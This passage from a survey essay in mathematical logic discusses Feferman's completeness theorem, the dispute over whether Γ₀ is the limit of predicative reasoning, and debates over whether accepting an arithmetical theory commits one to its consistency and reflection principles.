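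Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof that makes it easier to see where the knowledge is used. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering L that has an infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is false. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra step at the end, proves transfinite induction along L, which implies φ. But L represents an ordinal only if it has no infinite descending sequence, and therefore only if φ is true.

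They also determine how many steps are necessary if any computable ordering may serve as a notation. If φ is true and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for every", an ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime. This has two blocks, so the result for three blocks covers it. If the conjecture is true, some ordering of length ω + 1 leads to a proof, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find or recognise that ordering.

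Feferman showed that some systems of notations, with one notation for each ordinal that a computer can describe, yield every arithmetical truth. According to Walsh, however, identifying such a system is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths itself, so fixing one does not avoid the problem. A notation for a single ordinal cannot yield every arithmetical truth, since no computer can list the truths of arithmetic.

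The notations that logicians ordinarily use, such as the usual one for ε₀, contain no hidden test. Pakhomov and colleagues observe that with these notations the number of rounds of reflection does indicate how strong a theory is. But nobody has precisely defined what makes a notation natural. Another remedy is to let the reasoner continue only along orderings that it has already proved to have no infinite descending sequence, as Feferman did in his analysis of predicativism.

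## The predicativist and the ordinal Γ₀: a disputed case

In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently worked out how far a predicativist can reason. A predicativist takes the natural numbers as given and admits only sets defined from what is already available. Feferman and Schütte concluded that a predicativist can prove, for each ordinal below the infinite ordinal Γ₀, that it is well-founded, but cannot prove this of Γ₀ itself. Most logicians accept this limit, and Weaver's general argument began as an attack on it.

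### Definitions without a vicious circle

Predicativism began as a response to paradoxes. Jules Richard constructed one of them by listing all the real numbers that have a finite definition, and then defining a new number that differs from the nth number on the list in its nth decimal place. The new number has a finite definition, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every number there. Feferman's *Predicativity* recounts two diagnoses by Henri Poincaré. One is that the definition is circular, because it refers to a totality that would include the number being defined. The other is that there is no completed totality of definable numbers, since each comes into existence through a definition from earlier ones.

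A predicativist therefore rejects any definition of a set of natural numbers that refers to all sets of natural numbers, but accepts definitions that refer to all natural numbers. The restriction applies to forming sets, so statements about all sets can still be meaningful. Weaver's *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) compares the predicativist with a finitist, who can affirm that every natural number is even or odd without treating the numbers as a finished collection.

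### From 1 to Γ₀

A predicativist can study infinite ordinals through orderings of the natural numbers. For example, the ordering 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, … has length ω·2. An ordering is a well-ordering if every nonempty set of natural numbers has a first member under that ordering. Equivalently, if a set contains a number whenever it contains all the numbers earlier in the ordering, then it contains every number. Proving an ordinal well-founded means proving that a computable ordering of that length is a well-ordering. Let I(a) be the statement that a is an ordinal notation, meaning that a encodes a computable well-ordering.

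Γ₀ comes from a series of functions named after Oswald Veblen. Logicians write them φ with an ordinal as subscript, which has nothing to do with the formulas called φ so far. The first is φ₀(β) = ω^β. The next, φ₁, lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, starting with ε₀, and φ₂ lists those that φ₁ leaves unchanged. In general, φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. Now let

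γ₀ = 1 and γₙ₊₁ = φ_{γₙ}(0).

Then γ₁ is φ₁(0), or ε₀, and γ₂ is the first ordinal listed by the function with subscript ε₀. Γ₀ is the limit of this sequence, the smallest ordinal above every γₙ.

### Kreisel's proposal

Suppose the predicativist accepts a theory S₀ of numbers and sets of numbers. Repeatedly adding uniform reflection yields theories Sₐ, one for each notation a. Kreisel proposed that the predicativist should accept Sₐ if and only if they have already proved I(a) in a theory they accept. This condition excludes Turing's trick with Goldbach's conjecture.

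The definition looks circular because it defines predicative ordinals in terms of predicative proof, and predicative proof in terms of predicative ordinals. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) removes the circularity by building up the predicative ordinals in steps. Zero is predicative, and if a theory indexed by a predicative ordinal proves that a computable ordering is a well-ordering, the length of that ordering is predicative too.

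Each round of Kreisel's process relies on the fact, as Weaver states it, that over a weak base theory, arithmetical recursion up to α implies induction up to φ_α(0). Arithmetical recursion constructs a sequence of sets, one for each ordinal below α, with an arithmetical formula that defines each set from the ones before it. The proof of induction uses these sets where Gentzen's proofs of induction below ε₀ used more and more complex formulas. Sₐ proves that such sequences exist up to a, so a predicativist who accepts the theory for γₙ can prove γₙ₊₁ well-founded and then accept the theory for γₙ₊₁. Every ordinal below Γ₀ is below some γₙ, so finitely many rounds reach it, but Feferman proved that no finite number of rounds reaches Γ₀ itself.

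### Many inferences or one principle

Write Provₐ(A(n)) for the statement that Sₐ proves A(n). Kreisel's proposal assumes that, for each notation a and each formula A, the predicativist can take the step

(\*) from I(a) and Provₐ(A(n)), infer A(n).

Weaver asks why it should not then accept the general statement

(\*\*) for all a and n, if I(a) and Provₐ(A(n)), then A(n).

To use (\*), the predicativist must have proved I(a), whereas (\*\*) lets it reason from the supposition that I(a) holds. This is the difference between a rule and a conditional that came up with Löb's theorem, and here it determines whether the predicativist gets to Γ₀. Let aₙ be a standard notation for γₙ. With (\*\*), the predicativist can argue roughly like this:

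1. a₀ is an ordinal notation.
2. Suppose aₙ is an ordinal notation. By Feferman's work, the theory for aₙ proves I(aₙ₊₁), and the proof follows the same pattern for every n.
3. By (\*\*), aₙ₊₁ is an ordinal notation.
4. By induction, aₙ is an ordinal notation for every n, so Γ₀ is well-founded.

With (\*) alone, the predicativist can prove I(a₀), I(a₁), I(a₂) and so on, but not that I(aₙ) holds for every n. Weaver grants that a formal theory can have this limit. He notes that in a variant with infinite proof trees, the principle "if a well-founded proof tree proves A, then A" yields Γ₀ if adopted as an axiom schema, but if adopted as a rule it yields every ordinal below Γ₀ and not Γ₀ itself. He asks what a reasoner could believe that would justify every use of the rule but not the axiom schema.

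Step 4 applies induction to I(aₙ), a statement about all sets. Weaver's *what is predicativity?* (2006) quotes a message in which Friedman suggests that the predicativist may accept any finite number of axioms but not all of them, perhaps because it "cannot formulate a suitably meaningful predicate to which to apply induction". Tait's finitist has a defence of this kind, but it is less convincing for the predicativist. Predicativists usually accept induction on the natural numbers for every formula, and Avron's *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity* (2024) points out that Feferman's own finitary systems include it.

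Avron compares two theories that show how much this matters. ATR₀ has an axiom permitting arithmetical recursion along every well-ordering, which is a general principle similar to (\*\*). But it has induction only for sets, and its limit is Γ₀. Extending induction to all formulas gives the theory ATR, whose limit is the far larger ordinal Γ_{ε₀}. A reasoner can therefore accept a general principle and still stop at Γ₀, but only by giving up some of the induction that Feferman grants it.

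### Kreisel's three answers

Weaver rejects three replies by Kreisel. In the first, Kreisel holds that each extension is predicative once the predicativist has recognised the ordering as a well-ordering, but that the general principle is not predicative, because it involves the concept of predicative proof, which "has no place in predicative mathematics". Weaver objects that if (\*\*) involves this concept, so does every use of (\*). Moreover, (\*\*) as written mentions only I(a) and provability in Sₐ, and the language can express both. Kreisel's reply is more plausible if he means that having a proof of I(a) gives the predicativist something that the truth of I(a) alone does not, but he would then have to say what that is.

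Weaver finds the second reply "rather inscrutable" and offers a reconstruction in which predicative sets come in levels. Level 0 is empty, and level α + 1 contains the sets of numbers definable by formulas whose set variables range over level α. The proof that γₙ₊₁ is well-founded uses only sets at level γₙ. The proof for γₙ₊₂ uses sets at level γₙ₊₁, which are not available until the proof for γₙ₊₁ is complete. So the predicativist can accept each proof at some stage, but can't accept all of them at any single stage.

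On this reading, Kreisel explains how someone could accept every instance without accepting the general statement. But Weaver argues that the explanation would also stop the predicativist much earlier. Infinitely many levels lie between γₙ and γₙ₊₁, each built from sets that were unavailable before. Even to reach level ω, the predicativist must see that each finite level leads to the next and conclude by induction that all the finite levels exist, which already requires reasoning about sets they do not yet have. If the predicativist can do this for the finite levels, Kreisel must explain why they cannot do the same for γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on. This reading gives no explanation, although Kreisel may have meant something else.

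In his third reply, Kreisel proposes that the predicativist does not understand well-foundedness in general, but uses the formal derivation of I(a) as a schema, applying it only to properties whose meaning is already settled. If so, a reasoner who merely supposes I(a), as (\*\*) allows, has no derivation to work with. Kreisel expected the details to be implicit in Feferman's and Schütte's work but did not spell them out, and Weaver regards the reply as speculation about how an answer might go. Weaver adds that any such method of turning derivations into proofs of soundness could presumably be formalised in a single theory. The predicativist could then apply reflection to that theory once and obtain (\*\*).

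Koskensilta sketches how the method might work, following the proof that transfinite induction up to ε₀ yields uniform reflection for PA. The proof of I(a) guides the removal of intermediate lemmas from the infinite proof tree. The predicativist can follow this for a particular a and a particular conclusion, but lacks the general notion of a well-founded tree needed to see that all the cases are alike. On Koskensilta's account, Feferman needs only the fact that whenever I(a) is predicatively acceptable, so is uniform reflection for Sₐ. The predicativist does not have to accept this fact.

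Weaver agrees that Feferman needs only this, and asks for a justification. Koskensilta had conceded in the same message that the claim needed support and that he had little to offer at the time. His sketch suggests a possible reply to Weaver's point about a single theory. As a increases, the proofs of soundness might need stronger and stronger principles, as the consistency proofs for the fragments of PA do. If so, no single theory that the predicativist accepts would cover them all. But the need for stronger principles would have to be shown, and neither Kreisel nor Koskensilta showed it.

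### Feferman's answer

In 1979 Feferman proposed a system that does not mention ordinals. It consists of two linked theories and lets the reasoner introduce a symbol for an operation on sets after proving that the operation always has exactly one result. New symbols make further proofs possible, which justify further symbols. The ordinals the reasoner can reach are again exactly those below Γ₀.

Weaver quotes Feferman's answer to the general objection. The predicativist recognises the axioms for a new symbol as acceptable only at the stage that generates them. To affirm that the whole system is correct, the predicativist would have to understand all the symbols together, and "there is no stage in the generation process at which this is available".

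Weaver replies that the predicativist only has to accept the procedure for generating symbols, and does not need to understand every symbol in advance. He concedes that someone might accept each operation by grasping its construction, yet be unable to reason about the existence of operations in general. This looks like a coherent reasoner of the kind he challenged his opponents to describe. However, Weaver argues that such a person could not use Feferman's system, because several of its other rules require this general kind of reasoning. Defending the limit this way would require showing that the more restricted reasoner can still reach every γₙ.

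Feferman later constructed two more systems, also with limit Γ₀. Weaver admits that it seems unlikely that so many approaches would give the same wrong answer. He explains the agreement by saying that each one contains some device for getting recursion up to an ordinal from induction up to it, a step he considers impredicative.

### Induction for sets and for properties

Weaver's other objection is that the predicativist is not entitled even to (\*). His 2018 paper distinguishes two conditions on an ordering of the natural numbers:

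- (A) If a set contains a number whenever it contains all earlier numbers, then it contains every number.
- (B) If a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all earlier numbers, then it holds of every number.

For most mathematicians, (A) and (B) are equivalent, because any property P determines the set of numbers that have P. Predicativists cannot form this set if P refers to all sets, so they can infer (B) from (A) for arithmetical properties, but not in general.

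I(a) expresses condition (A). The natural argument that Sₐ is sound uses a case of (B), namely induction on the property "S_b is sound", where b is any notation up to a. The language of second-order arithmetic, which has variables for numbers and sets of numbers, cannot express this property. Kreisel's process needs less, only recursion up to a, but Weaver observes that this still requires (B) for a property with one quantifier over sets. Without some further argument, then, the predicativist may prove I(a) and still have no right to use Sₐ.

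According to Weaver, the people who have answered him in person say that the predicativist simply sees that recursion follows from induction. This brings back the earlier problem, because a predicativist with this ability ought to be able to notice having it, and so reach Γ₀. Alternatively, whenever a predicative proof shows that an ordering satisfies (A), some other predicative proof might show that it satisfies the necessary cases of (B). Weaver does not see how to prove this in general, but thinks it may be possible for the ordinals below Γ₀.

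Tait, who is not a predicativist and did not accept Weaver's general argument, largely agreed with this objection, though he prefers to put it in terms of the orders of predicative sets. Before using formulas of a new order β + 1, the predicativist should show that they are meaningful. For Tait, this means showing that if we break such a formula into components, then break up one of those, and so on, we always come to an end. An endless sequence of components would give an endless descending sequence of ordinals below β. The theory the predicativist already accepts can exclude such sequences only if they belong to the orders it covers. Tait is convinced that none exist outside those orders either, because he can read the proof as being about all sets. A predicativist cannot read it that way, and Tait did not think anyone had really answered this point.

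As in the measurable cardinal example, an outsider has a reason that the reasoner lacks. But this case does not support the limit. In the measurable cardinal example, Weaver could accept each C(n) himself by a finite check. If Tait is right, the predicativist has no comparable way of accepting each Sₐ.

Feferman seems to have seen the difficulty. Weaver (2018) quotes his 1979 remark that a well-ordering statement "on the face of it only impredicatively justifies" repeating accepted principles that many times. Feferman's 1991 system relies instead on a rule for substituting formulas for a schematic letter, which he called the weakest point in the case for the system's significance. Weaver (2005), in *Solomon Feferman's response to "Predicativity beyond Gamma_0"*, announced that Feferman had written a detailed critique of his paper. According to Weaver, the critique does not directly answer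 Tait's point, and he had the impression that Feferman thought his own later systems had replaced Kreisel's progression.

### Going past Γ₀

Weaver believes a predicativist can legitimately reach Γ₀ by another route and then go beyond it. This route uses a hierarchy of truth predicates, each applying to sentences that contain the earlier ones. Strong forms of (B) for smaller ordinals yield weaker forms for larger ones, and this replaces the doubtful step from (A). In *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022), Weaver describes a theory that proves induction up to each ordinal below Γ₀, and finds that the next theory in the series goes beyond Γ₀. He offers no new exact limit and suspects that there may be no well-defined one.

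Avron, who calls himself a true predicativist, starts from Poincaré's second diagnosis. If the universe of sets is never complete, a legitimate definition should pick out the same object however the universe grows. The set of even numbers passes this test. A set defined by "there is a set X such that …" may fail it, because adding sets to the universe can give it new members. On this basis, Avron develops a set theory without levels in which one can define Γ₀ and much larger ordinals as sets.

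Avron also criticises the hierarchy of levels that underlies the Feferman–Schütte analysis. Suppose the first level above the natural numbers contains the arithmetical sets, which we can define by referring only to numbers. Each of these sets is predicative. The next level refers to the collection of all of them, but Avron sees no way to define that collection except through the set of true arithmetical sentences, which is not itself arithmetical. So the hierarchy already requires principles that the theories based on it do not contain.

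Avron's conclusion depends on which operations for forming sets one admits, as well as on the test of invariance. Feferman used the same test to justify a rule in one of his own systems, and that system does not go past Γ₀. Weaver might also hesitate over the methods of proof, because he rejects the principle that a property holds of every set if it holds of each set whose elements all have it. He thinks the usual justification for this principle confuses (A) with (B). A proof in set theory that Γ₀ is well-founded would not persuade him if it relied on that principle.

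Avron describes Weaver as the only mathematician before him to reject the limit. But Sambin, who writes from a tradition that combines predicativism with intuitionistic logic, said in *predicativity* that he had nothing against going past Γ₀ and thought that Per Martin-Löf, the founder of that tradition's type theory, would agree. Friedman defends the analysis more modestly, as consistent with an idea of predicativity that has no unique meaning. Weaver rejects even this, replying that ordinary predicative mathematics needs ordinals only around γ₂, so mathematical practice gives no reason to pick out Γ₀.

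Everyone in the dispute accepts Feferman's theorem that Kreisel's process never reaches Γ₀. They disagree about whether any coherent view of mathematics would lead someone to accept exactly the theories in that process. I think Weaver has shown that the published defences do not describe such a view, but this does not prove that none exists.

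## Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Kreisel's process rests on the assumption that a predicativist who accepts a theory may then accept uniform reflection for it. Many logicians assume something similar about everyone, since it seems odd to accept a theory and doubt that it is consistent. In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean called this assumption the "implicit commitment thesis" and argued against it. As he words it, someone who accepts the axioms of S "is thereby also committed to accepting various additional statements" that the language of S can express but that are "formally independent of its axioms", so that S neither proves nor refutes them. The usual candidates are Con(S) and the reflection principles. Halbach points out that Dean restricts the thesis to ω-consistent theories that contain EA and whose axioms a computer can list. This excludes Presburger's theory,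 whose language has no independent sentences, and T, which refutes its own consistency.

### What "committed" might mean

The thesis could mean that someone who accepts S already accepts its soundness without noticing. This is false of a reasoner whose principles are exactly the axioms of S. It may be true of a person who reads PA as broadly as Koskensilta does, but then the extra statements follow from what the person explicitly accepts, so the commitment is not implicit.

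It could also mean that someone who accepts S ought to accept its soundness on reflection and would be irrational to refuse. Feferman seems to have held this view. He describes reflection as finding out what someone who accepts a basic system "ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds" (quoted in Horsten 2021, *On Reflection*).

Horsten defends only a permission. He holds that a person who knows only S can, in some circumstances, come to know that S is consistent without justifying this belief. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, observe that Dean writes about an obligation and Horsten about an entitlement. Both could therefore be right, and Horsten thinks they are.

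### Relying on consistency

Horsten describes a mathematician who accepts PA without reservation, has good reasons for its axioms and has never considered whether it is consistent. He supposes that her reasons for the axioms do not also justify Con(PA). She gets there in three stages:

1. She notices that she believes the axioms of PA, and that she would accept induction for any arithmetical formula whatever. By induction on the length of proofs, she concludes that she is disposed to believe everything PA proves.
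2. She realises that her commitment to PA would collapse if she derived a contradiction in it, so she has been relying on its consistency all along. She must now either weaken her commitment or believe that PA is consistent.
3. She works out how to code formulas as numbers and sees that Con(PA) expresses her new belief.

Stage 1 establishes premise 2 of the tempting argument. It needs induction for the property of being a sentence she is disposed to believe, which arithmetic cannot express, but adding this induction yields no new arithmetical theorems. If we read "she is disposed to believe x" as "PA proves x", the argument becomes a proof in PA.

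The new theorem comes from stage 2, and Horsten agrees that she has no justification for this step. He relies instead on the philosopher Crispin Wright's notion of entitlement. Wright holds that we are entitled to rely on a presupposition of an inquiry, such as the existence of an external world, if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. He allows us to trust such a presupposition but not to believe it, but Horsten thinks someone who has made it explicit may believe it too.

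The entitlement is only as good as the reasons for the starting theory. Someone who follows a guru merely because the guru seems holy can go through similar stages and come to believe that the guru is reliable, but is not entitled to this belief. Halbach objects that Horsten's thesis is too bold, because T is consistent but incompatible with its own consistency statement. Horsten can answer that Wright's first condition fails here, because someone who accepts T has a proof that Con(T) is false and so has a reason to think it false.

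The mathematician may also decline to take the step and go on using PA until a contradiction turns up. Horsten knows mathematicians who treat ZFC this way. (Castaldo and Głowacki argue in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* that even this attitude brings weaker but still non-trivial commitments.) But in Horsten's view, she is not entitled to keep her full belief in every axiom while remaining agnostic about consistency, because she would then regard as possible a situation that would undermine her belief in the conjunction of the axioms.

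This charge of irrationality is open to question. PA has infinitely many axioms, and no sentence of arithmetic is their conjunction. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and PA proves the consistency of each particular finite set. The mathematician therefore need not doubt any finite set she can name. She doubts only the general statement that every finite set of the axioms is consistent. Her position is uncomfortable, but calling it irrational assumes that a rational person who accepts every instance must also accept the general statement.

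### Mathematical certainty

Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, makes a stronger claim for a narrower range of theories. According to Brauer, anyone who is mathematically certain of S, under a description they can recognise as a list of statements they accept, already has grounds for being equally certain of every instance of local reflection for S.

A statement is mathematically certain for a person who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist do not make 1 + 1 = 2 less certain in this sense, but a test that shows a number to be prime only with high probability does leave mathematical grounds for doubt. Brauer gives Q as an example of a theory beyond such doubt.

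Let α state that the axioms of S hold. The argument has two premises:

- It is certain that if α, and φ is provable from the axioms, then φ.
- If "A implies B" is certain and A is certain, then B is certain.

If α is certain, so is "if φ is provable, then φ". The argument is about which grounds for doubt exist, so the reasoner doesn't have to go through it or even have a concept of truth. For Brauer, this makes the commitment implicit.

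The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that there is no mathematically plausible scenario in which the axioms hold and a provable statement fails. Brauer considers this obvious. But the model M, in which PA's axioms hold and 0 = 1 is "provable" but false, looks like such a scenario. The natural reply is that the "proof" in M is not a real proof. A reasoner who can give this reply understands something about numbers that the axioms of PA do not capture. Brauer sees this issue for uniform reflection, on which he stays neutral, but it already arises for local reflection.

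Brauer also derives a consequence that closely resembles the tempting argument. Nobody can be mathematically certain that a theory with a computable list of axioms contains exactly the mathematically certain statements. Anyone who was certain of this could also be certain that the theory is consistent, but the theory wouldn't prove its own consistency. Such a theory may still exist, as Gödel allowed in his lecture, provided that our belief in its correctness falls short of certainty.

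The argument does not extend easily to theories that we believe with good reason but without certainty. The corresponding assumption would be that anyone justified in believing a theory's axioms is in a position to justifiably believe whatever follows from them. An inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which nobody is ever in a position to justifiably believe, so the assumption implies that nobody could ever be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That seems too strict, because Gottlob Frege had good reasons for the axioms of his logic before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

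### From believable instances to a believable generalisation

Cezary Cieśliński proposed a formal theory of such commitments in 2017. He adds to S a predicate for sentences that are believable, meaning roughly that someone who accepts S has a reason to accept them unless there is some other reason not to. Everything S proves is believable, and if φ and "if φ then ψ" are believable, so is ψ. Two further rules let the extended theory conclude that a sentence is believable once it has proved that sentence, and that "for every n, φ(n)" is believable once it has proved that φ(n) is believable for every n.

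The argument for uniform reflection is much like the one from the version of Parikh's rule for general statements. S proves that every statement of the form "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)" is provable, so all these statements are believable, and by the last rule so is uniform reflection for φ. Accepting uniform reflection, rather than just concluding that it is believable, is a further step that the reasoner takes outside the theory.

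With T in place of S, the theory proves that Con(T) is believable. It also proves that the negation of Con(T) is believable, because T proves that negation. It follows that every sentence is believable. A reasoner who discovers this has good reason to give up T, which seems the right result.

Głowacki and Łełyk argue that their formal results favour Cieśliński's theory of believability over its main competitors, but they find that it does not do everything he wanted. Some philosophers hold that truth has no hidden nature and that sentences of the form "φ is true if and only if φ" tell us everything about it. These sentences do not imply Tarski's general clauses on their own, but they do once we add uniform reflection. These philosophers would therefore like accepting a theory to bring uniform reflection with it. A standard objection to their view is that if truth has no substance, it should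 not help to prove new facts about other subjects. Głowacki and Łełyk find that a generalised form of this objection applies to Cieśliński's theory in its current formulation, so the theory does not show that truth is "epistemically light".

The rule for general statements also makes a large assumption, that if every instance of a general statement is believable, then so is the general statement. The rule concludes only that the statement is believable, not that it is true, but someone who questions the step from instances to the general statement will still question the rule.

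### Invariance and reflection

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai (2022) tried to derive reflection principles from weaker assumptions about commitment. Their *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) restates these assumptions as two axioms. Com(S) is the set of statements that accepting S commits a reasoner to, where S comes with a particular formula that picks out its axioms. The two axioms refer to S₂¹, Samuel Buss's weak theory of arithmetic. The functions that S₂¹ proves total are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

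- **Invariance.** Suppose that S₂¹ proves of some such function that it turns every proof in S into a proof of the same sentence in S*. Then Com(S) is contained in Com(S*).
- **Reflection.** Suppose that S₂¹ proves that φ(n) is an axiom of S for every n. Then Com(S) contains "for every n, φ(n)".

For any S that contains S₂¹, these axioms yield uniform reflection. Fix a formula φ.

1. Let S* be S with all the statements "if m codes a proof in S of φ(n), then φ(n)" as extra axioms, one for each m and n.
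2. S₂¹ proves that these are all axioms of S*. By Reflection, Com(S*) contains the general statement for all m and n, which is uniform reflection for φ.
3. S already proves each extra axiom, and a fast calculation finds the proofs. S₂¹ can verify this, so it can turn proofs in S* into proofs in S.
4. By Invariance, Com(S*) is contained in Com(S), so Com(S) contains uniform reflection for φ.

The axioms require no commitments beyond uniform reflection, because the set of theorems of S plus uniform reflection satisfies both axioms. When Łełyk and Nicolai let commitments generate new commitments, they obtain any number of rounds of uniform reflection below ω², and they conjecture that the process reaches at least ω^ω.

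The Reflection axiom allows the step from instances to the general statement only when the instances are axioms. On its own, this is harmless for theories like PA. Łełyk and Nicolai show that if S contains EA and all its axioms come from a schema into which one may put any formula, then S already proves the general statements Reflection provides. For example, suppose φ(n) is the induction axiom for the formula "x + n = n + x". PA also proves "for every n, φ(n)", because induction applies to formulas with several variables. Invariance is also harmless on its own, since it holds if Com(S) contains just the theorems of S.

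Together, Invariance and Reflection remove the restriction to axioms. Any list of theorems can be added as axioms, and if their proofs are easy to find, Invariance leaves the commitments unchanged. We can add "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA" for each n. PA proves each of these statements, and the two-case argument shows that it does so for every n. Reflection then yields Con(PA). Łełyk and Nicolai use statements of this kind to derive the consistency of a version of ZFC.

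Reflection is plausible when a reasoner accepts all the axioms φ(n) for a common reason, as with a schema it understands. In the example, the reasoner accepts each extra axiom only because a calculation confirms it, and the calculations have nothing in common that would support the general statement. Under Invariance this difference doesn't matter, because commitments depend only on what follows from what. A reasoner who wants to stop at PA can therefore reject Invariance on the ground that commitments also depend on why one accepts an axiom.

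Łełyk and Nicolai discuss a case in which the step from instances to the general statement is valid. Suppose set theory has a name for every set, and the axioms do not contain these names. A proof of φ(c) for one such name c then uses nothing specific about c, so replacing c with a variable turns it into a proof that φ holds of every set. In this case the Reflection axiom adds nothing, and uniform reflection is no stronger than local reflection. This argument does not apply to numerals because PA's axioms contain zero and the stroke, so a proof about the numeral for 7 can use facts that hold only of 7.

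### The finitist

If accepting a theory always commits a person to uniform reflection for it, then accepting EA commits them to PA, since uniform reflection for EA yields full induction. Dean objects that some well-known positions in the philosophy of mathematics stop short of PA and seem coherent. He calls a theory S epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements S cannot prove.

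Dean's first example is Tait's finitist, for whom acceptable mathematics is exactly that of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PRA has a symbol for each primitive recursive function, with axioms that show how to calculate it. The finitist can follow any particular primitive recursive definition, such as that of multiplication as repeated addition, and accept the axioms for the function it defines.

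To accept PRA as a whole, the finitist would have to see that every definition of this form produces a function. Brauer quotes Tait as explaining that the finitist cannot even formulate this claim, because it involves the general notion of a function.

More than vocabulary is missing. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on be a computable list of all primitive recursive functions of one variable, and let U(k, n) = fₖ(n). If U were primitive recursive, then U(n, n) + 1 would be too, so it would equal fₖ(n) for some k. Setting n = k would then give U(k, k) = U(k, k) + 1, which is impossible. So U, like the Ackermann function, is computable but not primitive recursive.

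The natural argument that PRA is sound needs a function like U, because checking the equations in an arbitrary proof requires evaluating any function that might occur in it. But a particular proof contains only finitely many function symbols, so the finitist can work through their definitions and check the proof with functions already available. The finitist therefore accepts every theorem of PRA, one proof at a time, though no single finitist function checks all proofs.

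Brauer concludes that Dean's example does not count against his own version of the thesis, which applies only if the person recognises the axioms, under some description, as statements they accept. The finitist can study the program that lists PRA's axioms, but cannot recognise that everything on the list is acceptable. Horsten's account gives a similar result. His finitist refuses the induction in stage 1 because it is not a finitist proof. She might still guess from her past behaviour that she accepts whatever PRA proves, and so become entitled to believe that PRA is consistent, but it would not be irrational for her to decline to guess.

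On these replies, Dean's objection works against the original thesis but not the revised one. If accepting the axioms of PRA means accepting each of them, the finitist does so without being committed to Con(PRA). If it means accepting the claim that they all hold, the finitist does not accept PRA, and only an outsider can describe the finitist's position as "accepting PRA".

### Isaacson on PA, and Nelson on exponentiation

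Daniel Isaacson holds that PA is complete for a natural class of arithmetical truths, those we can perceive directly from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers or derive from other such truths. Gödel's sentence for PA is true, but to see this we must understand that it expresses its own unprovability and that PA is consistent. In Isaacson's view, this understanding involves "hidden higher-order concepts", and the truth about Goodstein sequences likewise depends on ideas from outside arithmetic. Dean infers that PA is epistemically stable too, because a grasp of the numbers justifies only PA.

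Brauer partly agrees. A very intelligent animal might understand the natural numbers and reason correctly from the axioms of PA without having a general concept of proof, and it would not be committed to reflection principles. Brauer therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have this concept or can acquire it. People meet this condition, so the restriction matters little if the question is about human knowledge.

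Isaacson's position is more vulnerable than the finitist's. According to *Implicit Commitments of Theories of Arithmetic* (Colclough, 2023), Isaacson justifies PA by a conception of the natural numbers as the smallest collection that contains the starting number and is closed under taking successors. This conception supports induction for every property, including truth, and therefore supports the informal proof that PA is sound. Isaacson could reply that truth is not an arithmetical concept, but that would show only that soundness lies outside pure arithmetic. Someone who has the concept of truth and accepts PA for Isaacson's reason can still informally prove that PA is sound.

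*The implicit commitment for arithmetical theories and its semantic core* adds a third example. The mathematician Edward Nelson doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every n. He thought that the usual calculation of 2ⁿ by repeated doubling does not show that it exists, because the number of steps is as large as the numbers in question. S₂¹ fits this view because it does not prove that exponentiation is total.

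Adding uniform reflection to S₂¹ would rule out Nelson's position. By a standard result about weak theories, S₂¹ proves that each statement "2ⁿ exists" is provable in S₂¹. These proofs use more complicated formulas to avoid writing out 2ⁿ. Uniform reflection then implies that 2ⁿ exists for every n, which is what Nelson doubted. Even if his doubt is unreasonable, it would be strange if accepting S₂¹ were enough to refute it.

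### Overthinking

Halbach raises a different kind of objection, which he calls the "overthinking objection", in slides dated 9 March 2026 and partly based on joint work with Riccardo Bruni and Andrea Cantini. If accepting S commits us to its soundness, then to the soundness of the resulting theory, and so on, the series may end in a contradiction even though S was reasonable. The thesis would then imply that we must not accept S.

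T is a poor example because it is unreasonable from the start. Halbach's first serious candidate is PA with a truth predicate that also applies to sentences containing that predicate. It adds Tarski's clauses for "not", "and" and "for every", and extends induction to all formulas. The theory proves no arithmetical sentences that PA doesn't, and it proves that every theorem of pure logic is true. After any finite number of rounds of global reflection, its arithmetical theorems are all still true. But the union of these finite stages is ω-inconsistent, and applying global reflection to that union produces a contradiction.

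Here a single round of reflection does no harm, so the example threatens only the claim that commitments continue into the transfinite. Halbach's other example is a theory that becomes inconsistent after one round of uniform reflection. It has infinitely many truth predicates, True₀, True₁, True₂ and so on, each of which applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. No predicate applies to sentences containing itself, which normally prevents paradox. Before reflection is added, the theory's arithmetical theorems are all true, because any finite part of the theory has a model in which the numbers are the ordinary ones.

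A defender can deny that these theories are reasonable but must then explain what is wrong with them, other than that they do not survive reflection. Restricting the thesis to sound theories would not help, because Halbach requires that a person be able to tell whether a theory meets the thesis's conditions. Otherwise the person could not make the commitment explicit. But someone who could tell that S is sound would not need the thesis. Halbach considers the objection undecided until there are more examples and a sharper statement of the thesis.

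Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is a "delusion". He thinks that people who accept PA readily accept a theory of truth for it too, put together an informal proof of soundness, and then forget the additional assumptions. With less familiar theories they lose this confidence, and it becomes unclear which assumptions they would need. He also remarks that he would not accept Horsten's route to consistency in place of a proof in a logic exam. The results about CT⁻ support his explanation for PA, since they identify induction for truth as the assumption that people are likely to overlook. However, the informal proof may not persuade someone who really doubts PA's consistency, because that person should also doubt that all the axioms are true.

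### Commitments that add no arithmetic

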